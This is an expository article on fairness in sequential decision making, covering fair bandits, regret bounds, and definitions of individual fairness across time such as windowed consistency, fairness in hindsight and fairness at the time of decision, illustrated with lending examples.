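# Fairness in sequential decision making where individuals arrive one at a time

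## How deciding about people one at a time differs from classifying them all at once

Fairness in sequential decision making is the study of how to treat people fairly when decisions about them are made one at a time, often with a rule that changes as results come in. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts mostly work this way. The subject draws on two older fields. Research on algorithmic fairness supplied definitions of equal treatment, most of them written for a fixed classifier that sorts a whole population at once. Online learning, a branch of machine learning, supplied the theory of decisions that also produce data. Much of the subject is about where the two conflict.

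A lender that has just opened in a new town receives applications one at a time. Each arrival is a *round*, and the total number of rounds is the *horizon*, T. In each round the lender sees the applicant's file (income, employment, credit history), which is the *context*, and immediately approves or declines the application. The lender's *policy* is the rule that turns the file and everything that has happened so far into a decision or into probabilities of decisions. The lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan. Most of the theory assumes that this result comes in before the next applicant does, though real lenders usually wait longer.

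### Fairness criteria for a single batch

Suppose for a moment that all the applications lie on the desk together and the lender has a finished classifier to run on them. Write Ŷ = 1 for an approval, Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay, and G for the applicant's group, A or B. *Demographic parity*, also called statistical parity, requires equal approval rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

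Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeated two objections to this condition. A lender can meet it by approving good risks in one group and arbitrary people in the other, as long as the percentages match; this can happen without malice where data on one group are thin. And if repayment rates differ between the groups, the condition rules out even a perfect predictor. Their alternative, *equalized odds*, compares only people whose true outcome is the same:

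P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

When y = 0, this condition equalizes false positive rates (approval rates among people who would default). When y = 1, it equalizes approval rates among people who would repay, and therefore false negative rates. Requiring only the y = 1 half gives a weaker condition, *equal opportunity*, and a perfect predictor always satisfies both conditions.

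Hardt and colleagues call these criteria oblivious, meaning that whether a classifier satisfies them depends only on the joint distribution of decision, group and outcome. The definitions assume that there is one such distribution and that somebody can estimate it.

A different tradition starts from pairs of people. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, defined *individual fairness* as the requirement that people who are similar for the task receive similar treatment. Their classifier M gives each person x a probability distribution M(x) over outcomes, and a metric d(x, x′) measures how far apart two people are for the purpose at hand. The classifier is fair if, for every pair,

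D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

where D measures the distance between two distributions. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition: it caps how fast the output may change as the input changes. One natural choice for D is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. With only two outcomes the condition then shrinks to |p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′), where p is the chance of approval. If two files lie 0.05 apart, their approval chances may differ by at most five percentage points.

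Individual fairness depends on the metric d. Dwork and colleagues suggested that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organization might propose it, and they considered its availability one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They also showed that a decision rule can satisfy a group criterion without being fair to individuals. For example, a lender could satisfy demographic parity while deliberately choosing unqualified members of one group, to build a record that "justifies" excluding the group later. Individual fairness, in turn, guarantees approximate parity only when the two groups are distributed similarly under the metric.

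### Learning while deciding

Batch learning assumes that learning ends before decisions begin. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, describes it as analysing a training set and then deploying the result without changing it further. In online learning, data collection, analysis and action form a loop. Several versions of this loop recur in the fairness literature, differing mainly in how much the lender sees after each decision.

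*Prediction with expert advice* is the version with the most information. Let the lender have K candidate rules, say ten different cut-off scores, which the theory calls experts. In each round the lender follows one of them, then sees how every one would have done, with a loss ℓₜ(i) between 0 and 1 for expert i. The yardstick is *regret*, the total loss beyond that of the best single expert in hindsight. If aₜ is the expert followed in round t,

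R(T) = Σₜ ℓₜ(aₜ) − minᵢ Σₜ ℓₜ(i)

A standard method called Hedge starts every expert at weight 1 and in each round follows an expert chosen at random with probability proportional to its weight. After each round it multiplies expert i's weight by e^(−εℓₜ(i)), so experts with higher losses are followed less often. The bound in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) implies that the expected regret is at most εT + (ln K)/ε when losses lie between 0 and 1. Choosing ε = √(ln K / T) makes this 2√(T ln K). The bound holds for any order of arrival, even if later applicants do not resemble earlier ones.

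For ten cut-offs and 10,000 applicants, the bound comes to about 303 extra mistakes, or 3 per cent of rounds. That is a good guarantee for the lender's accounts, but a much weaker one for a group of 300 people among those applicants. Regret is summed over all applicants, so the bound allows every extra mistake to fall on that group.

In a *bandit problem* the lender sees less. It has K options, called *arms*, picks one in each round and observes only that arm's reward. (The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits.) Say the lender has three loan products and offers one to each arrival without looking at the file. Arm a has an unknown mean reward μ(a), and the best arm has mean μ*. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, defines regret here as

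R(T) = μ*·T − Σₜ μ(aₜ)

The formula uses mean rewards, so the lender is penalized for offering an inferior product but not for bad luck. But to discover which product is best, the lender has to offer some it knows little about. Making a decision partly to learn from its result is called *exploration*. It had an ethical side from the beginning, since the original application, according to Slivkins, was designing medical trials that would yield useful data while harming patients as little as possible.

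The main tool for rationing exploration is the *confidence interval*. If the lender has tried arm a in n of the rounds so far and the average reward was μ̄(a), the interval runs from μ̄(a) − r to μ̄(a) + r, with a radius of

r = √(2 ln T / n)

The true mean lies inside the interval with probability at least 1 − 2/T⁴. The number of samples, n, depends on earlier results, so the rewards collected are not an ordinary random sample. Slivkins handles this by imagining a tape of rewards for each arm, fixed in advance, from which the lender reads the next cell each time it picks that arm. The interval then holds for every possible length of tape at once. The UCB1 algorithm picks the arm whose interval reaches highest. An interval can reach high because the arm has done well or because the lender has hardly tried it, and both are reasons to pick the arm. UCB1 keeps expected regret to the order of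 √(KT ln T). Spending an initial block of rounds on pure trial and then committing to one arm gives regret that grows faster with the horizon, at the order of T^(2/3).

It can be hard to tell from rates like these how many people the trials involve. In Seldin's analysis of a slightly different version of UCB1, an inferior arm may need up to 6 ln T / Δ² trials before its interval is narrow enough to rule it out, where Δ is the gap between its average reward and the best arm's. With Δ = 0.2 and T = 10,000 applicants, up to about 1,380 people could receive the inferior loan.

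A real lender reads the file first. That makes the task a *contextual bandit*: in each round a context xₜ arrives, the lender picks an arm, and the reward depends on both. No single arm suits everybody any more, so the object of learning is a policy. In the formulation that *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2015) describes for problems with a set Π of candidate policies, the lender competes with the best policy in the set. If μ(x, a) is the mean reward of arm a in context x,

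R(T) = max over π in Π of Σₜ μ(xₜ, π(xₜ)) − Σₜ μ(xₜ, aₜ)

The choice of Π usually gets less scrutiny than it should. If Π contains unfair policies, the regret includes the *price of fairness*, the extra regret or lost value that a fairness constraint causes. If Π contains only fair policies, the regret excludes that price and measures only the value lost by not knowing the best fair policy at the start. The same rate of regret in two papers can therefore measure quite different things.

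### What changes when applicants arrive in sequence

The most obvious difference is that the lender must make each decision final before seeing later applicants. In the batch setting, Dwork and colleagues could find the best fair classifier with a linear program, an optimization that considers every pair of people at once. A lender in round 40 cannot do this because 39 decisions are already fixed and the remaining applicants are unknown. An early approval that looked harmless may constrain later decisions or make them look unfair by comparison.

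The decision rule can also change between applicants. A fixed classifier gives two people with identical files the same chance of approval. A learning policy may not, because if one applies in March and the other in June, the lender may have revised its estimates in between. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) adds that exploration introduces randomness, so the same inputs can lead to different decisions. If both applicants had a 60 per cent chance and only one was approved, the result is consistent with the Lipschitz condition. If the chance itself fell from 60 to 30 per cent, the condition is violated, provided that it is applied across time. Whether it should be is disputed, because a lender held to its earliest decisions may be unable to act on what it learns.

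Decisions also determine which data arrive. With *full feedback*, the decision maker learns the true outcome after every decision. The lender has *one-sided feedback*, because it learns the outcome only for people it accepts. Lee and colleagues note that a bank cannot know whether a declined applicant would have repaid. *Fairness in Learning-Based Sequential Decision Algorithms* (Zhang and Liu, 2021) describes the same situation in hiring, where an employer learns whether an applicant was qualified only after hiring them. One-sided feedback is close to bandit feedback, but differs because a refusal always earns the lender zero. After an approval the lender therefore knows what either choice would have earned, but it learns nothing from a refusal. It cannot use Hedge in its plain form, because it cannot score the more lenient cut-offs on someone it turned away.

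This leaves the lender more uncertain about some groups than others. Suppose the lender has made 2,000 loans in one group and 50 in another, with a horizon of 10,000. By the formula above, the radius for the average repayment rate is about 0.10 in the first group and 0.61 in the second. Since the rate must lie between 0 and 1, the lender knows almost nothing about it in the second group. If the lender declines applicants when it is uncertain, that radius never shrinks. Lee and colleagues expect this to affect groups that lenders excluded in the past the most, because lenders have the least data on them. Loans can also change the borrowers, and Zhang and Liu divide the literature by whether past decisions reshape the underlying population or leave it unchanged.

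When people are decided about one at a time, fairness becomes a property of a process rather than of a single classifier. The group criteria of Hardt and colleagues apply to one classifier with one joint distribution of decision, group and outcome. A lender who updates after every round uses up to T different policies over T rounds, each with its own joint distribution, and under one-sided feedback never sees the outcomes of the people it declined. One can require every policy to meet the criteria, or require the series to meet them on average. Equalized odds is harder still, because an arbitrary order of arrival can prevent a learner from combining low regret with equal error rates even when every expert it follows has equal error rates.

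### Three models that share the word "arm"

Papers on fair bandits use the same terms for situations that have little in common, and a guarantee for one situation is often meaningless in another.

In the *treatment model*, the arriving person is the context and the arms are the possible decisions about that person. Our lender fits this model, with "approve" and "decline" as arms, or a range of loan sizes. *Individual Fairness in Hindsight* (Gupta and Kamble, 2018) uses a version in which the decision x is an amount between 0 and 1. The bank loses x if the borrower defaults and gains βx if the borrower repays, where β is the value of the interest per unit lent. Only one person is present in each round, so people can be compared only across rounds.

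In the *candidate model* several people arrive together and the arms are the people. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, let k loan applicants appear in each round, one from each of k populations, and the lender picks one. Applicant j has a context xⱼᵗ, and the expected reward is fⱼ(xⱼᵗ), where the function fⱼ is unknown and may differ between populations (the same test score can mean different things for people with and without private tutors). Regret compares the chosen applicant with the best one present:

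Σₜ maxⱼ fⱼ(xⱼᵗ) − E[Σₜ f of the chosen applicant]

*Merit fairness* forbids giving any candidate a higher chance of being chosen than another whose expected outcome is at least as good. It applies only within a round, so this week's candidates are not compared with someone who applied last week.

In the *recipient model*, the arms are parties who remain from round to round and can receive attention or work in each. Slivkins lists crowdsourcing among the applications of bandits, where a platform decides which workers get which tasks. Similarly, the lender might distribute customer enquiries among a dozen local brokers. Each broker is present for the whole run, so we can measure the share of rounds each has received, and the lender can later compensate a broker for a week with few enquiries.

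Confusing the two models does damage when a guarantee meant for one is applied to the other. "Every arm receives at least a tenth of the rounds" is a sensible protection for brokers. In the treatment model, where declining is an arm, the same rule forces the lender to decline at least a tenth of its applicants, whoever they are. Zhang and Liu note that an arm in the candidate model may stand for either a specific individual or a demographic group. If it stands for a group, a rule about arms protects the group's share of selections but does not determine which of its members the lender selects.

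### The choices in any formulation

Even once the model is clear, a fairness constraint leaves several things to settle.

| Choice | Possible answers | What the answers mean for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Similar individuals; candidates in the same round; demographic groups | Two applicants with near-identical files; two people competing for one loan; all of group A and all of group B |
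| Time | Every round (*per-round constraint*); the whole run (*long-run constraint*) | Equal approval chances today; equal approval rates by the end of the year |
| Quantity | Probabilities; realised outcomes | The chance that each applicant had; the loans that each applicant got |
| Direction | Past people only; past and future people | No applicant does worse than a similar earlier one; no two similar applicants ever differ much |

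Salem, Gupta and Kamble (2021), in *Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision*, sort earlier work into four types of constraint: those that apply to each period separately, those that depend on past decisions, those that also depend on the outcomes of those decisions, and those on statistics of the whole run. Merit fairness belongs to the outcome-dependent type, because the lender may favour one candidate only once the results so far justify it with enough certainty. The last row of the table matters because, when a decision is made, it can be compared only with earlier ones. Gupta and Kamble observe that if a bank gives A a loan and later gives B, a similar applicant, a much larger one, A had no grounds for complaint on the day A's loan was decided.

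A small example shows how much these answers matter. Ten people apply to a lender, six from group A and four from group B. The third column lists facts the lender does not have when it decides.

| Round | Group | Would repay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | yes | approve |
| 2 | B | yes | decline |
| 3 | A | no | approve |
| 4 | A | yes | decline |
| 5 | B | no | decline |
| 6 | B | yes | approve |
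| 7 | A | no | decline |
| 8 | A | yes | approve |
| 9 | B | yes | approve |
| 10 | A | no | decline |

Over all ten rounds, the lender approves three of six applicants from group A and two of four from group B, so an auditor who looks at the totals finds equal approval rates of 50 per cent. In the first five rounds, though, the lender approves two of three applicants from group A and none from group B. In the last five, it approves one of three from group A and both from group B. The later decisions even out the group totals, but they affect different people. Applicant 2, who would have repaid, is refused a loan and gains nothing when applicant 9 is approved.

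Comparing error rates gives a different result. Among applicants who would repay, the lender approves two of three in each group, so equal opportunity holds over the run. Among those who would default, it approves one of three in group A and rejects the only one in group B, so equalized odds fails. The lender can't determine either result from its own records, because they contain repayment results only for rounds 1, 3, 6, 8 and 9.

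Suppose that applicants 1 and 4 submitted identical files, and so did applicants 2 and 6. Under a rule that compares each applicant only with earlier ones, the refusal in round 4 is unfair because applicant 1 had already received a loan. The approval in round 6 is acceptable because applicant 6 did better than applicant 2. Under a rule that compares applicants with both earlier and later ones, both pairs are treated unfairly. These judgments are based on realised outcomes. If fairness is judged by each applicant's probability of approval instead, every decision in the table might be fair. A lender who tossed a fair coin for every applicant would treat everyone alike in every round and could still have produced this table.

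Chance alone could easily produce the gap in approval rates seen in the first half. With three applicants from A and two from B, a fair coin would produce a gap at least that wide a quarter of the time. Over all ten rounds, it would produce exactly equal rates only about 12 per cent of the time. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) therefore treats group fairness in a sequence as an emergent property, one that nobody can expect to see in a handful of decisions. The thesis also warns of the opposite error, since a policy can be fair up to a fixed horizon T and biased from round T + 1 onwards. A constraint that covers only the first T rounds will never catch that bias.

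Demographic parity in every round does not guarantee parity over the year. Suppose a lender approves 80 per cent of applicants from each group in the first half of the year and, when money gets tight, 20 per cent from each in the second half. If 90 people from group A and 10 from group B apply in the first half, and 10 from group A and 90 from group B apply in the second, the lender meets demographic parity in every round but approves 74 per cent of group A and 26 per cent of group B over the year.

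## Treating similar people consistently at different times

A lender that learns as it lends will eventually want to offer $15,000 in June to an applicant whose file is identical to that of someone it offered $5,000 in March. If individual fairness applies across time, the lender has to offer $5,000 again and cannot use the information it has paid for.

Researchers have tried two ways to relax the requirement that similar people be treated consistently at different times. One stops comparing two people once enough others have applied between them. The other allows the terms offered to similar applicants to improve over time but never get worse. Both assume that the distance d between two applicants' files is known, although later methods learn it from an auditor's complaints.

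### Comparing only recent arrivals

In 2018 Heidari and Krause, in *Preventing Disparate Treatment in Sequential Decision Making*, restricted individual fairness to people who arrive close together. They had in mind US employment law, under which a rejected applicant can point to a similarly qualified person whom the employer treated better. Their learner gives each arrival t a score ŷₜ between 0 and 1. For the lender, let the score be the share of a loan that it expects the applicant to repay, with better terms for higher scores. The scores are (γ, K)-consistent if any two people at most K arrivals apart satisfy

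|ŷₜ − ŷₛ| ≤ d(xₜ, xₛ) + γ

K is the window length, and γ is how far scores may differ even for identical applicants. With K = 50 and γ = 0.1, the scores of two identical applicants within 50 arrivals of each other can differ by no more than 0.1.

Their algorithm, Consistently Follow The Leader, works on top of any ordinary learning method and corrects its scores:

1. Train a model on all the outcomes so far and let it score the new applicant.
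2. Go through the last K applicants. Each one sets a permitted range for the new score, from ŷₛ − d − γ to ŷₛ + d + γ, where d is that person's distance from the new applicant.
3. Keep the part that all K ranges have in common.
4. If the model's score lies in that part, use it. Otherwise use the nearest end.
5. Observe the true outcome and add it to the data.

Suppose the last 50 applicants include one whose file is identical to the new applicant's, whom the lender scored 0.40, and one at distance 0.2 from the new applicant, whom it scored 0.65. The new score must be between 0.30 and 0.50 to be consistent with the first, and between 0.35 and 0.95 to be consistent with the second. If nobody else in the window is similar enough to matter, the new score must therefore be between 0.35 and 0.50. If the lender's model now predicts 0.70, the closest score it can give is 0.50.

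The ranges always share at least one value. If two of them did not overlap, the triangle inequality would imply that the two earlier scores were further apart than the condition allows, and the algorithm would never have issued both.

Heidari and Krause proved that if the underlying method needs N rounds to find a sufficiently accurate rule, the lender can follow that rule without further correction after at most N + K/γ rounds. This is because, once the method has settled on a rule, the largest recent gap between the issued scores and the rule's own scores starts at no more than 1 and shrinks by at least γ every K rounds. For K = 50 and γ = 0.1, the extra wait is at most 500 rounds.

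The wait can be about that long. If all applicants have the same file and all repay in full, but the lender scores the first one 0, it can't fully correct the scores right away, even if it sees its mistake at once. The next 50 applicants can get no more than 0.1, the 50 after them no more than 0.2, and the scores reach 1 only with the 451st applicant after the first. The lender's error on the first applicant therefore gives 450 others a score it knows is too low.

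With an unlimited window, every later score must stay within 0.1 of the first, so a lender that starts with a score of 0 must keep scoring people at 0.1 or less even when it knows that the correct score is 1. A better way of choosing the first score does not solve this problem. If the lender cannot tell in advance whether everybody will repay or nobody will, any method of guessing between the two will be wrong at least half the time in one of those cases.

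The bound requires full feedback, which real lenders don't have, and the rule the lender ends up with must itself be individually fair. If that rule needs a tolerance η of its own, the wait becomes K/(γ − η), so η = 0.05 would double the 500 rounds to 1,000. If η exceeds γ, the scores may never catch up with the rule. For yes-or-no decisions, the guarantee covers only the probability of a yes. Heidari and Krause would have preferred to compare actual outcomes, since they think people care mainly about what they get. But then each identical applicant in the window would have to receive the same answer as the one before, and a first refusal could be repeated indefinitely.

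The definition also protects applicants with common files better than those with rare ones. When similar people apply often, each one limits how far the next score can move, so scores change gradually. If an applicant with an unusual file gets 0.1 and the next similar person arrives 51 places later, with nobody similar in between, the lender may give that person 0.9. A window counted in arrivals can also cover very little time, since a busy lender might process 50 applications in a morning.

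Heidari and Krause tested the method in 2018 on two public data sets. The first, Crime and Communities, has 122 features for each of 1,994 American communities, and the task was to predict the rate of violent crime. Without correction, the model's successive predictions met the condition only with a tolerance above 0.8, so the theorem did not apply at the tighter settings they tried. Errors grew as they lengthened the window (with γ fixed at 0.5) and grew faster as they tightened the tolerance (with K fixed at 10). The second data set, Adult Income, showed very similar trends. They concluded that consistency did not slow learning considerably. This is thin evidence about lending, because the communities in the first data set are not applicants and the experiments revealed every true outcome. Later work has applied the same kind of window to prices, requiring them to stay close to those a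 customer group saw over the past k periods.

### Why permanent consistency makes learning too expensive

Gupta and Kamble started from the cost to the decision maker. Let aₜ be the size of the loan in round t, from 0 for a refusal to 1 for the full amount, say $20,000. They assume that everybody prefers a larger loan. A policy satisfies *fairness across time* if, for every pair of rounds t and s,

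|aₜ − aₛ| ≤ λ · d(xₜ, xₛ)

where λ sets how much difference in treatment a given difference between files can justify. Two people with the same file must get the same loan whenever they apply.

This condition causes a lender lasting losses only if the lender has to learn who will repay. A lender that already knows can work out the best individually fair rule on the first day and keep to it. Gupta and Kamble proved that no policy satisfying the condition can beat that rule by more than a fixed amount, however many people apply.

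Suppose all applicants look alike and the lender does not know which of two worlds it is in. In the good world a full loan earns one unit on average, and in the bad world it loses one unit, with smaller loans in proportion. The lender must give the first applicant some amount a, and consistency then requires it to give everyone else a as well. In the good world it should have lent the full amount, so it forgoes 1 − a per round. In the bad world it should have lent nothing, so it loses a per round. These losses add up to 1, so in at least one world the lender loses at least half a unit per round, or 5,000 units over 10,000 applicants. It may know which world it is in by the tenth applicant, but it still has to lend a to everyone who follows.

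The general proof is similar. If two possible models of the world have different best rules, those rules differ on some kind of file. A person with that kind of file arrives first with positive probability, and any decision the lender makes will be wrong by a fixed amount under at least one of the models. Regret therefore grows in proportion to T. Relaxing λ over time does not help, because the distance between identical files is zero and remains zero when multiplied by any λ.

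Gupta and Kamble argue that the passage of time cannot justify treating someone worse than a similar person who came before them. They therefore refused to count the date as part of an applicant's file, which would avoid the consistency requirement by making otherwise identical applicants in March and June look different. Heidari and Krause, by contrast, use a window that permits worse treatment of the later applicant once enough people have applied in between.

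### Letting terms improve but never worsen

Their alternative, *fairness in hindsight*, keeps only half of the condition. For every earlier round s,

aₜ ≥ aₛ − λ · d(xₜ, xₛ)

A new applicant must receive a decision at least about as favorable as those similar people received before, and it may be more favorable by any amount. The loan for a given application can increase over time but never decrease.

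This makes a large first loan dangerous, because the lender can't take it back from anybody who comes later. Gupta and Kamble's algorithm, Cautious Fair Exploration or CaFE, therefore starts low. It assumes that the lender has a finite list of models, one of which is true, and it proceeds as follows:

1. Lend everyone the same small amount ε, whatever their file.
2. After each result, work out how likely all the results so far are under each model. Stop exploring once one model has beaten each of its rivals by a factor of T at some point.
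3. Treat that model as true and compute the best individually fair rule in which nobody gets less than ε. Use it for all remaining applicants.

The policy is fair in hindsight because everyone in the first phase gets the same loan, no loan in the second phase is smaller than that, and the second-phase rule is individually fair. Requiring a factor of T limits to 1/T the chance that a given false model beats the true one.

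Choosing ε is the hard part. A small ε makes exploration slow, because nearly everybody repays a tiny loan and a repayment then reveals little. If ε is large, the lender must go on lending that much to people it has found to be bad risks. Gupta and Kamble describe the first effect with an exponent M: as ε shrinks, the information from each applicant falls no faster than ε^M. Leaving out constants, exploration then costs about (log T)/ε^M and the permanent floor costs about εT. Setting ε = T^(−1/(M+1)) keeps both in check and gives regret of order

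T^(M/(M+1)) · log T

If small loans are as informative as large ones, M is 0 and the regret is only of order log T.

Gupta and Kamble give the example of a bank that does not know whether younger or older applicants are more likely to default. Suppose half the applicants are young, and at the full loan of $20,000 one age group defaults 40 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Both rates fall in proportion to the size of the loan, so M is 1. Suppose also that the bank would lose money on a few applicants at any loan size, so that the floor has a cost. For T = 10,000, the recipe sets ε at 1/√10,000 = 0.01, which is a loan of $200. The bound is 100 × 9.2, or about 920, before constants. The constant for exploration is nearly 5 here.

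| Starting loan | Default rates in the two age groups | Applicants, on average, before the bank can tell which is which | Most that the floor can cost over 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 0.4% and 0.1% | about 4,400 | 100 full loans |
| $2,000 | 4% and 1% | about 430 | 1,000 full loans |
| $20,000 | 40% and 10% | about 34 | 10,000 full loans |

The recipe specifies how ε should shrink as T grows, but it doesn't recommend $200 as the starting loan. If only a few applicants are hopeless cases, the bank might well do better by starting at $2,000. The early applicants certainly would, since roughly 4,000 fewer of them would get only a token loan. The definition of fairness gives the bank no reason to choose the higher start. Gupta and Kamble also note an easy case in which the best loan for everybody is at least $1,000 under every model, so the bank can start at $1,000 and lose nothing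 to the floor.

No policy that is fair in hindsight can improve on the exponent M/(M+1) in the worst case. A policy that raises loans before the evidence is strong may be unable to lower them if they turn out to lose money, while one that waits gathers evidence slowly because the loans are still small. In the example Gupta and Kamble built to prove this, a lender without the constraint could make one full loan, learn from the result whether such loans make money, and have a total regret of at most 1. With M = 1, the constraint raises the regret to nearly the order of √T, so almost all of it is due to the fairness constraint.

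CaFE also requires the horizon T in advance, but a real lender has no fixed closing date. Algorithms for an unknown horizon usually start with a short one and restart with a longer one when it runs out. Here a restart would mean smaller loans, which fairness in hindsight forbids, and Gupta and Kamble proved that no policy can do well for both a short horizon and a much longer one. The results also assume that the profitability of each kind of loan never changes. If a recession changes it, a lender bound by fairness in hindsight still has to offer the terms it offered in the boom. Under Heidari and Krause's window, the old terms would gradually stop binding the lender, at a rate determined by K and γ.

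### Fairness at the time of decision

Salem and colleagues extended the one-sided idea to any rule that compares what different people or groups get, such as "students pay at most 90 per cent of the adult price". A sequence of decisions satisfies *fairness at the time of decision* if each new decision follows the rule when compared with every decision made up to then. For example, if the rule is that women's average salary in a role must be at least men's, and vice versa, then women's average salary in 2022 must be at least what men's was in 2022 and every earlier year. Average pay is then equal within each year and can rise from one year to the next. If the rule also compared each year with later years, average pay could never change.

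The latest version of the work, by Salem and colleagues, appeared online in June 2025 and in the March–April 2026 issue of *Operations Research*. It focuses on groups and requires that a group receiving a decision have no reason to envy what any group gets now or got in the past. An earlier draft defines this with an agreed slack. For example, if adults may pay up to $5 more than young people, today's adult price can be at most $5 above the lowest price young people have ever paid, and no higher than any earlier adult price.

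This rules out the standard ways of searching for the best price, which try points on both sides of the current one and go back after overshooting. The algorithm in Salem and colleagues' 2022 draft moves in one direction only. Think of a lender raising its loan size step by step towards the most profitable level:

1. Try two nearby loan sizes, the smaller one first, and estimate from the results how steeply profit is rising.
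2. Compute the next step from the smaller of the two sizes, which builds in a margin against overshooting.
3. If the step is too short to get past the larger size, move the two test points closer together and measure again.

With two groups, the algorithm alternates between them. When one group could gain from being raised further but this would give the other reason for envy, the algorithm raises both together from then on.

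The results are much more favorable than Gupta and Kamble's. In the journal version, Salem and colleagues prove regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for smooth convex costs that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Roughly, this means that the cost curve is steep wherever the cost is well above its minimum, so the algorithm cannot get stuck in a flat region there. In the 2022 draft, they assumed strong convexity, which is a stronger condition, and obtained √T only for two groups. For more groups, they obtained T^(2/3) and conjectured that √T was possible. Since √T is also the best achievable rate without any fairness constraint in the strongly convex case, envy-freeness increases regret by at most logarithmic factors in that case.

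This model relies heavily on small decisions being as informative as large ones, which isn't true when a bank learns nothing from tiny loans. The smoothness of the profit curve also matters. Salem and colleagues cite two parallel papers on decisions that can only move in one direction, where the profit curve has a single peak but may have sharp corners. There the best rate worsens from T^(2/3) to T^(3/4), or from about 460 to 1,000 at T = 10,000, ignoring constants. Even the good rates take a long time to show. When Salem and colleagues simulated prices in 2022, using demand curves for 35 products of a British online retailer, they had to use fewer repeated trials than the theory prescribes, because the prescribed number was too large for short horizons.

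### Whether early applicants have a complaint

The bank that starts with $200 loans satisfies fairness in hindsight. It lends $200 to about 4,400 people regardless of their files, then lends thousands to someone with the same file as many of them. This is allowed because the early applicants did as well as anyone before them, and the later ones did better. A bank that declined everyone forever would also satisfy this criterion.

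Salem and colleagues acknowledge that the idea serves the decision maker, because on the day of each decision the records contain nobody similar who did better, so an applicant claiming discrimination has no example to cite. It also helps applicants by stopping a bank from quietly giving them worse terms than similar people received earlier. But it doesn't account for an early applicant who may later find out that someone similar was treated better.

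Gupta and Kamble defend the asymmetry by citing legal precedent. Under the doctrine of *stare decisis* (standing by what has been decided), a ruling binds similar future cases, but courts seldom reopen old cases because of a new ruling. They add that the law is often strict about new questions and relaxes later, as when a legislature decriminalizes something, and that shops mark down unsold goods.

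The analogy with legal precedent supports only part of the definition. Precedent explains why a decision should be consistent with earlier decisions but not necessarily with later ones. But it requires courts to decide like cases alike, which counts against a more generous ruling as much as a harsher one. In a dispute between two parties, a ruling that is generous to one is also harsh to the other. Precedent gives no reason to let the next litigant receive fifty times as much on the same facts, and courts do not give their first litigants poor results in order to learn from them.

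Markdowns are a closer match, though shoppers can wait for the sale. Gupta and Kamble consider whether loan applicants would also wait until exploration is over. They think most could not wait long, because people usually need a loan for something urgent. This reasonably answers the worry that applicants will game the system, but it also means that the small loans go to people who cannot wait.

Gupta and Kamble describe a hard case for fairness in hindsight. The first people to apply to a bank's new loan programme may be in dire need, and need may be correlated with group membership. Suppose 5,000 people apply from each of two groups, and the exploration phase covers 4,400 of them, 3,000 from group A and 1,400 from group B. If everyone in that phase gets $200 and later loans average $10,000 in both groups, group A averages $4,120 overall and group B averages $7,256. This happens even though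 the bank never looked at group membership and every decision was fair in hindsight. Gupta and Kamble doubt that such a lender could learn good decisions while satisfying both group fairness and fairness in hindsight, and they leave the exact trade-off as an open problem.

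## Giving similar people similar chances while the rule is still being learned

A lender can avoid the problem of permanent consistency by comparing only applicants who face the same version of its rule. Two similar people who apply in the same round must have similar chances of approval, but the lender may change everybody's chances before the next round. Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018) chose this version in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* partly because permanent consistency can rule out low regret even for a lender that is allowed a few violations.

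That leaves two difficulties. Individual fairness needs a distance between files, and usually nobody has written one down. And even a lender that knows all the distances will find a smooth rule harder to learn than a sharp cutoff. (From here on, a bare d stands for the number of features in a file, while d(x, x′) is still the distance between two files.)

### Learning the distances from an auditor's objections

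Gillen and colleagues had in mind a regulator who can recognise unfairness but cannot define it with a formula. In their model, k applicants arrive together and the lender chooses one of them by lottery. An auditor then looks at the lottery and lists exactly the pairs of applicants whose chances differ by more than the distance between their files, without saying by how much.

Merit fairness needs no auditor because it compares people by their expected outcomes, which the lender has to learn anyway. Gillen and colleagues wanted a measure of similarity that could differ from expected outcomes. For example, a regulator might want to ignore features people cannot change, such as race or age, or a college might want to favour a disadvantaged group even if it expects lower grades from the students it admits.

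Their method assumes that the auditor's judgements follow a *Mahalanobis distance*, which multiplies each file by an unknown matrix A and then takes the ordinary straight-line distance:

d(x, x′) = ‖Ax − Ax′‖

The matrix determines how much each feature counts, alone and in combination with others. The square of this distance is a linear function of d² unknown numbers, so objections about one pair of applicants also carry information about other pairs. When the lender already knows how profitable each applicant is, a round goes as follows:

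1. Guess the distance between every two applicants.
2. Compute the most profitable lottery that respects these guesses.
3. If the auditor objects to a pair, record that the guess for that pair was too large.
4. If the auditor accepts a pair whose chances differ by the full guessed distance, record that the guess was not too large.
5. Learn nothing from the other pairs.

For example, the lender might guess a distance of 0.3 between two applicants and give them chances of 0.5 and 0.2. If the auditor objects, the true distance is below 0.3. Suppose the same two files come in again and the lender guesses 0.15. If the auditor accepts a gap of 0.15 between their chances, the true distance is between 0.15 and 0.3.

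The full algorithm learns profitability at the same time. Its regret against the best fair lottery is of order k²d² log T + d√T, up to further logarithmic factors, regardless of the order in which people arrive. The number of rounds in which it exceeds a permitted difference by more than ε is of order k²d² log(d/ε). The regret bound requires ε to be about 1/T, so this number grows very slowly with T, but it is large even when T is small. With k = 4 applicants per round, d = 10 features and T = 10,000 rounds, k²d² log(dT) is about 18,400 before constants, which is more than the number of rounds.

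### Turning an objection into training data

If 20 people apply, an auditor who must list every unfair pair has 190 pairs to check. In *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2022) ask the auditor to report only one pair per round, and only if some pair's decisions differ by more than the permitted amount plus a set tolerance. They don't require a formula for distance. The auditor's distances must be symmetric and nonnegative, but they need not satisfy the triangle inequality and may change from round to round. Each of the k applicants gets a separate decision, and the lender later learns every outcome.

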